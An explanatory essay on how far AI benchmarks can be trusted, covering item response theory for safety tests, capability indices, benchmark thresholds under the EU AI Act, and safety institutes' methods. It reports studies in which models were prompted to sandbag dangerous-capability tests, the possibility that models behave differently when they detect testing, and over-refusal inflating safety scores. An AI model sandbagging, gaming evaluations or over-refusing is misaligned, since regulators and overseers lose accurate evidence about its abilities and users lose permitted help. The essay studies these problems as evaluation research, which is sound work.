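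Kearns acknowledges several other limits. He makes no causal claim, and writes that future work should move from exploratory to confirmatory analysis. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has since applied confirmatory analysis to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, to separate real differences in ability from noise in the rankings. All of Kearns's subtasks are multiple-choice, so the factors could partly reflect skill with that format. None of the subtasks tests safety, where Kearns thinks the need is most urgent.

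### What safety tests have in common

Later researchers have applied item response theory to safety, using a related method that works with single questions instead of whole benchmarks. In a common version, the probability that a model gives the desired answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. *Position* (2025) explains that two models with the same number of correct answers can therefore get different ability estimates if one of them fails the questions that discriminate best.

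*BenchMIRT*, released by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, extends this to several abilities at once. The researchers used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions, drawn from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The software had no information about which benchmarks tested reasoning and which tested safety, but it recovered two main dimensions that matched general reasoning and safety.

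Scores on two safety benchmarks, BBQ and WMDP, followed reasoning much more closely than safety. The result for BBQ, which tests for bias, agrees with what Desai and colleagues found by a different method. WMDP asks about dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. It counts a model's failure to supply the dangerous knowledge as a success, and models that reasoned better got lower scores, so a "safe" result may just mean that a model is not very capable.

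Ai2 also found differences within benchmarks such as WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should answer. Scores on the harmful requests tracked safety, while scores on the harmless ones tracked reasoning, so their average is hard to interpret.

The number of abilities researchers find depends on which tests they include. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

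Two tests that reward refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated strongly and negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal. This fits the trade-off that Desai and colleagues found. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more of everything.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names are "not necessarily validated constructs". One reason for caution is that the three groups of benchmarks match the three ways of scoring the answers. Language models judged all the tests in the refusal group, searches for set phrases scored both tests in the contextual harm group, and smaller automatic tools scored the two in the truthfulness group. Do-Not-Answer is in the truthfulness group even though it tests whether models refuse harmful requests.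 The trade-off between refusing and answering is probably real, since shared scoring would not produce a negative correlation. But the other two factors may partly reflect the scoring method, which is the danger Campbell and Fiske warned about in 1959.

### Too many questions, too few models

Item response theory developed around exams that thousands of people sit. AI researchers often have tens of thousands of questions but only a hundred or so models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated such data with known true abilities and compared four ways of estimating those abilities under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could rank models unreliably when there were few models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

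Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this problem in their own data. They split their models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 questions from the AdvBench benchmark that discriminated best between models, and checked those questions on the other half. The questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. This rose to 68% when the researchers added assumptions that ruled out extreme values.

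Kearns's thesis largely avoids this difficulty because it uses thousands of models and only 19 average scores for each. But average scores cannot show when a benchmark's questions measure different things, as WildJailbreak's do.

### One number for everything

The research organisation Epoch AI has gone in the opposite direction from Kearns and made the general factor its product. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, based on 41 benchmarks by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

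expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores rise with capability. A model needs about 13 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but about 35 on another benchmark, WeirdML. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index includes an S-shaped curve and a separate amount of noise for each benchmark, but it does not use model size or computing power. Given Kearns's results, this omission may do little harm. It also lets the index cover systems from the leading AI companies, which generally do not publish the parameter counts that the structured capabilities model requires.

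Epoch AI argues for a single number because benchmark scores are so strongly correlated. It found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The high correlations are useful for a general index, but the small difference between them is a problem for anyone who wants to measure maths or coding ability separately.

Combining benchmarks into a single number loses some information. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 when OpenAI released it, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led a software engineering version of the index by 167 to 164. A company choosing a coding assistant from the overall ranking would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

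Pooling benchmarks also does not remove the faults that many of them share. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models. It also acknowledges that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, seem to do this more, so the index might make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. Researchers also cannot assume that most of the individual benchmarks are sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch's latest reviews had rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, with too little information to judge another four.

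Epoch has also compared the index with how well models do Epoch's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

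## What follows for regulators and AI safety institutes?

Lawmakers have begun to write benchmarks into AI rules, and a government decision based on a misleading score is harder to undo than a company's choice of coding assistant. Kearns and colleagues have written surprisingly little about this. The main text of Bean and colleagues' review contains only one clause about it, a warning that weak benchmarks can lead to "policy implications that are not grounded in robust evidence". The review's eight recommendations are for people who build benchmarks rather than regulators who use them.

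In its press release, the Oxford Internet Institute warned that unsound benchmarks could mislead regulators about how capable or safe AI systems are. It credited this warning to the study, whose own wording is more general. The Institute also mentioned the EU AI Act and offered regulators the study's checklist.

In the thesis, Kearns cites Article 51 of the EU AI Act to support the claim that accurate measurements of ability are essential to governing AI. Kearns concludes that policymakers need clear descriptions of what models can do, which researchers can't supply without trustworthy measurements. Kearns wants recommendations to policymakers to draw on several disciplines, but doesn't say what a regulator should do with a doubtful score.

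### Benchmarks in the AI Act

The press release quotes the Act as calling for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". That phrase does not appear in Article 51, which sets out how to classify models rather than how to assess risks. The classification still matters because companies have extra duties if their general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are classed as having "systemic risk".

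The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the law as it stood in July 2026. A model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match those of the most advanced models. Evidence can include "indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also add a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it.

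A large model can therefore enter the class without any benchmark results. Benchmarks matter mainly for models below the threshold and for the Commission's own decisions. Annex XIII lists them among the criteria for those decisions, along with a model's number of parameters, training data, computation, and kinds of input and output.

In recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of its explanatory paragraphs, lawmakers call the computing threshold an initial one and say benchmarks should supplement it. They add that both "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risks. That is close to requiring construct validity, and few published benchmarks come with evidence that would meet that requirement.

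Training computation is only a proxy for a model's ability. Leaked test questions can't distort this measure, but it doesn't reflect how well the developer used the computation. Kearns's results give some support to using benchmarks as well, since a model's scores on other tests predicted its result on an unseen test far better than its parameter count did.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, list other uses for benchmarks under the Act. They expect benchmarks to help companies show that AI systems the Act classes as high-risk meet its requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. All seven authors work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but wrote in a personal capacity.

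Much of the detail for general-purpose models is in a code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Eriksson and colleagues note that early drafts named benchmarks as an example of best-in-class evaluation. The final code, published in July 2025, lists them as one of several methods, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks. Companies that sign must also guard against models that underperform on purpose, and their evaluations need both internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the test) and external validity (it carries over to other settings). These requirements partly meet what Kearns and colleagues want, but a result can carry over to new settings even if nobody has defined what it measures.

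### A legal threshold made of benchmark scores

The Joint Research Centre has published an outside proposal for applying Article 51. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) would combine scores on benchmarks of general ability into one number, using weights from principal component analysis. Its example benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (science), MATH-level-5 (maths) and HumanEval (programming). The authority enforcing the Act would set the threshold by choosing a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want an update every six months and an expert group to oversee the choice of benchmarks. The proposal is not the Commission's position, though the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects it and its companion studies to inform regulatory work.

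Faults in one test could change whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the four benchmarks had equal weight and the threshold was an average of 70. A model that deserved scores of 80, 60, 75 and 61 would average 69 and stay below the threshold. If leaked questions raised its maths score by eight points, its average would rise to 71 and it would cross. A company whose model deserved an average of 71 could get it under the threshold by making it deliberately underperform by eight points on one test.

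Before the proposal appeared, Kearns had argued in a thesis that the main component produced by the same method largely reflects model size. This criticism may matter less for Article 51, where the legal question is whether a model is among the most capable. A crude measure of general ability could be good enough for that even if it mostly followed size, though it would then add little to the computing threshold. The criticism is more serious if officials treat the measure as evidence of a particular danger, because none of the four example benchmarks tests whether a model would help with an attack. The Joint Research Centre commissioned a separate study of safety tests, Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025).

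### False alarms and false reassurance

The same inflated score can make a model seem more useful or more dangerous than it is, depending on who reads it. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for coding competitions. Eriksson and colleagues report that the model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. It had probably memorised the answers. Anyone who trusted the results on the older problems would have overestimated the model, whether they were an employer judging its programming skill or an official worried about AI-written malware.

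Medical imaging provides a clearer case of false reassurance. One model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The model was much worse at identifying untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital needs to find.

Safety tests have an extra weakness, because a company that wants to stay out of a regulated class may want its model to do badly. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers successfully prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, a behavior known as sandbagging, while keeping up their scores on harmless ones.

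False alarms also do harm. A regulator may require unnecessary safeguards for a harmless model, or spend scarce expert time on it while a more dangerous one gets less attention.

In biology, a trial with people can test a worry about AI more directly than a quiz can. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Someone who had judged the models by their answers to biology questions might well have expected a difference.

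The trial is better evidence about novices at a laboratory bench than any multiple-choice test, but a regulator could easily overinterpret it. A non-significant difference does not prove that there was no effect, and people with some training might benefit where novices did not. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result does not show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 could help. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use harmless substitute tasks. Someone then has to argue that success at those tasks is evidence about making a weapon, which is again a problem of construct validity.

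### What the institutes do

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, partly side with the critics. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped write the review, though that does not make its recommendations institute policy. The institute also released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and its researchers published HiBayES, a statistical framework for estimating how uncertain the results are.

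Benchmark-style tests are only part of the UK institute's work. In 2024, it listed its methods as automated tests, red-teaming by experts, tests of AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Kearns and colleagues' criticism therefore applies less directly to the institute than to a company that announces a model with a table of scores. But the other methods need the same scrutiny. If experts spend a week failing to get dangerous instructions out of a model, that doesn't show that an attacker with more time would also fail.

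The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends statistical models for evaluating AI in *NIST AI 800-3* (2026). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already uses some of these models. According to Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), one CAISI evaluation combined item response theory with secret tasks, the same supporting software for every model, and limits on how much text the models could generate. The evaluation reported cost as well as ability.

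Costa also describes how such models can be used to distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from expected accuracy on the larger population the questions came from. Officials usually care about the larger population, so scores need the error bars that Miller recommends. But even the best statistics can't establish that questions of that kind reveal the danger an official has in mind.

### How far should officials trust a score?

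Eriksson and colleagues think people place too much trust in benchmarks. They reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and grouped the complaints under nine headings, including weak construct validity, poor documentation, commercial incentives and gaming. In one study they cite, only four of 24 leading language model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. They want benchmarks to meet the same standards of transparency and fairness as the models.

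Eriksson and co-authors slanted their review toward criticism by starting from well-known critical papers, following the citations, and by default leaving out papers that propose new benchmarks. The review can therefore show what kinds of fault exist but not how common they are. The team also doesn't seem to want regulators to give up on benchmarks, since Eriksson and two of the co-authors edited the proposal to base a legal threshold on them.

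Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the people who measure AI models work under the same competitive pressures and incentives as the people who build them. Better definitions would not fix this, because a company could follow every recommendation in the review and still publish only the tests on which its model does well. This is a reason to have public institutes as well as better benchmarks.

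Some researchers at AI companies are also dissatisfied with benchmarks. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Anthropic, accept in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that common benchmarks have validity problems, but point out that testing each system case by case rarely scales. An institute with a few weeks to examine a new model faces both problems.

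Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, explain the reliance on benchmarks in a similar way. Leaders use them because they are numerical and cheap to repeat, even when the question is about something else. A manager who knows that a model has a hallucination rate of 11%, for instance, still doesn't know which users will meet the errors or whether they will notice them. Schwartz and Waters want abstract tests, studies of particular workplaces, and long-running observation across many sites. Their forum plans to run such trials for sponsors, so they have an interest in the answer, but the gap they describe is real, since a safety institute can test a model before release and still know little about what millions of people will do with it.

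Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts nearly all the criticisms but still sees a use for benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he observes that scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but rankings often do. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

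This helps with some legal questions more than others. The test in Article 51 is whether a model is among the most advanced, which is roughly a question about rank. But regulators can't tell from rank alone whether a model is safe enough to release, because the safest of ten models may still be unsafe.

Hardt also warns that rankings of language models are less stable. Developers train them on different material, so a weaker model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top. The proposed EU threshold could have a similar problem, since the weights in principal component analysis depend on which models are in the sample.

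Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, suggest correcting for unequal preparation by training every model on the same practice material before the test. This compares the models' potential, which would suit an official who wants to know what a model could do after further training. It would be a poor way to test harmlessness, because a model that had just practised refusing harmful requests might pass however it behaved at release. Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

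Two other Oxford researchers, Osborne and Barez (2026), argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* that new tools for measuring safety are urgently needed. In *Maike Osborne*, a Future of Life Institute page, Osborne objects to basing consequential decisions on a single figure from a fixed benchmark, with no account of how uncertain the figure is or when it stops being true. Osborne thinks a safety claim should come with stated assumptions and an expiry date, because developers keep updating the systems it describes.

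That adds to Kearns's argument, because even a valid test result can go out of date. A regulator who relies on an old result may be judging last year's model. Osborne also raises a harder problem, that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. If so, researchers may not be able to predict from any test how a model will behave in use.

### Forecasts from a narrow base

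Governments also need to anticipate AI progress, and many forecasts of it extend a trend in benchmark scores. Costa set out to build such a forecast but audited the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) come from a single programme run by the research organisation METR. The programme estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

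Costa does not criticise METR's work, but the 52 results come from one set of tasks, so they are not independent confirmations, and any flaw in the tasks could affect them all. Only seven systems had both a time horizon and a public estimate of training computation, so a forecast linking the two would rest on those seven. No closed model from 2026 in the sample had such an estimate.

Changes to a test can also mislead forecasters. METR has revised its task set, and Costa compared the two versions on seven systems. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, so if one model's horizon was double another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one (95% interval roughly 2.0 to 2.6). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake part of the revision's effect for faster progress. Costa chose the systems specifically for the study, so the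 percentages do not describe all AI research. Forecasting is still possible, but forecasters should say which version of which test they are extending and how they joined it to the previous one.

### Does doubting benchmarks breed complacency?

Someone could take all this as permission to stop worrying. If the scores are unreliable, perhaps the models are less capable than people fear.

Events in 2026 make that hard to believe. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Interpreting a proof doesn't require a benchmark. Mathematicians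 or proof-checking software can verify each step, and the answers could not have leaked because the problems were unsolved.

Forecasters' record is also a reason not to be complacent. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, and the general public did worst. Some of the evidence is a benchmark score. Todd had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. But contaminated test questions can't explain why superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count the figure was $100 billion by July.

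None of this contradicts Kearns and colleagues, who argue that a bad test leaves a claim unsupported, not that the claim is false. A model's proofs are strong evidence of its mathematical ability but almost no evidence that it is harmless, since a model that can settle a famous conjecture may or may not refuse to help someone write malware. If a regulator finds that a company's safety tests are invalid, the sensible response is to ask for better evidence before relying on the model. The case for insisting on that evidence is stronger when the model is more capable, because a mistaken safety claim would do more harm.
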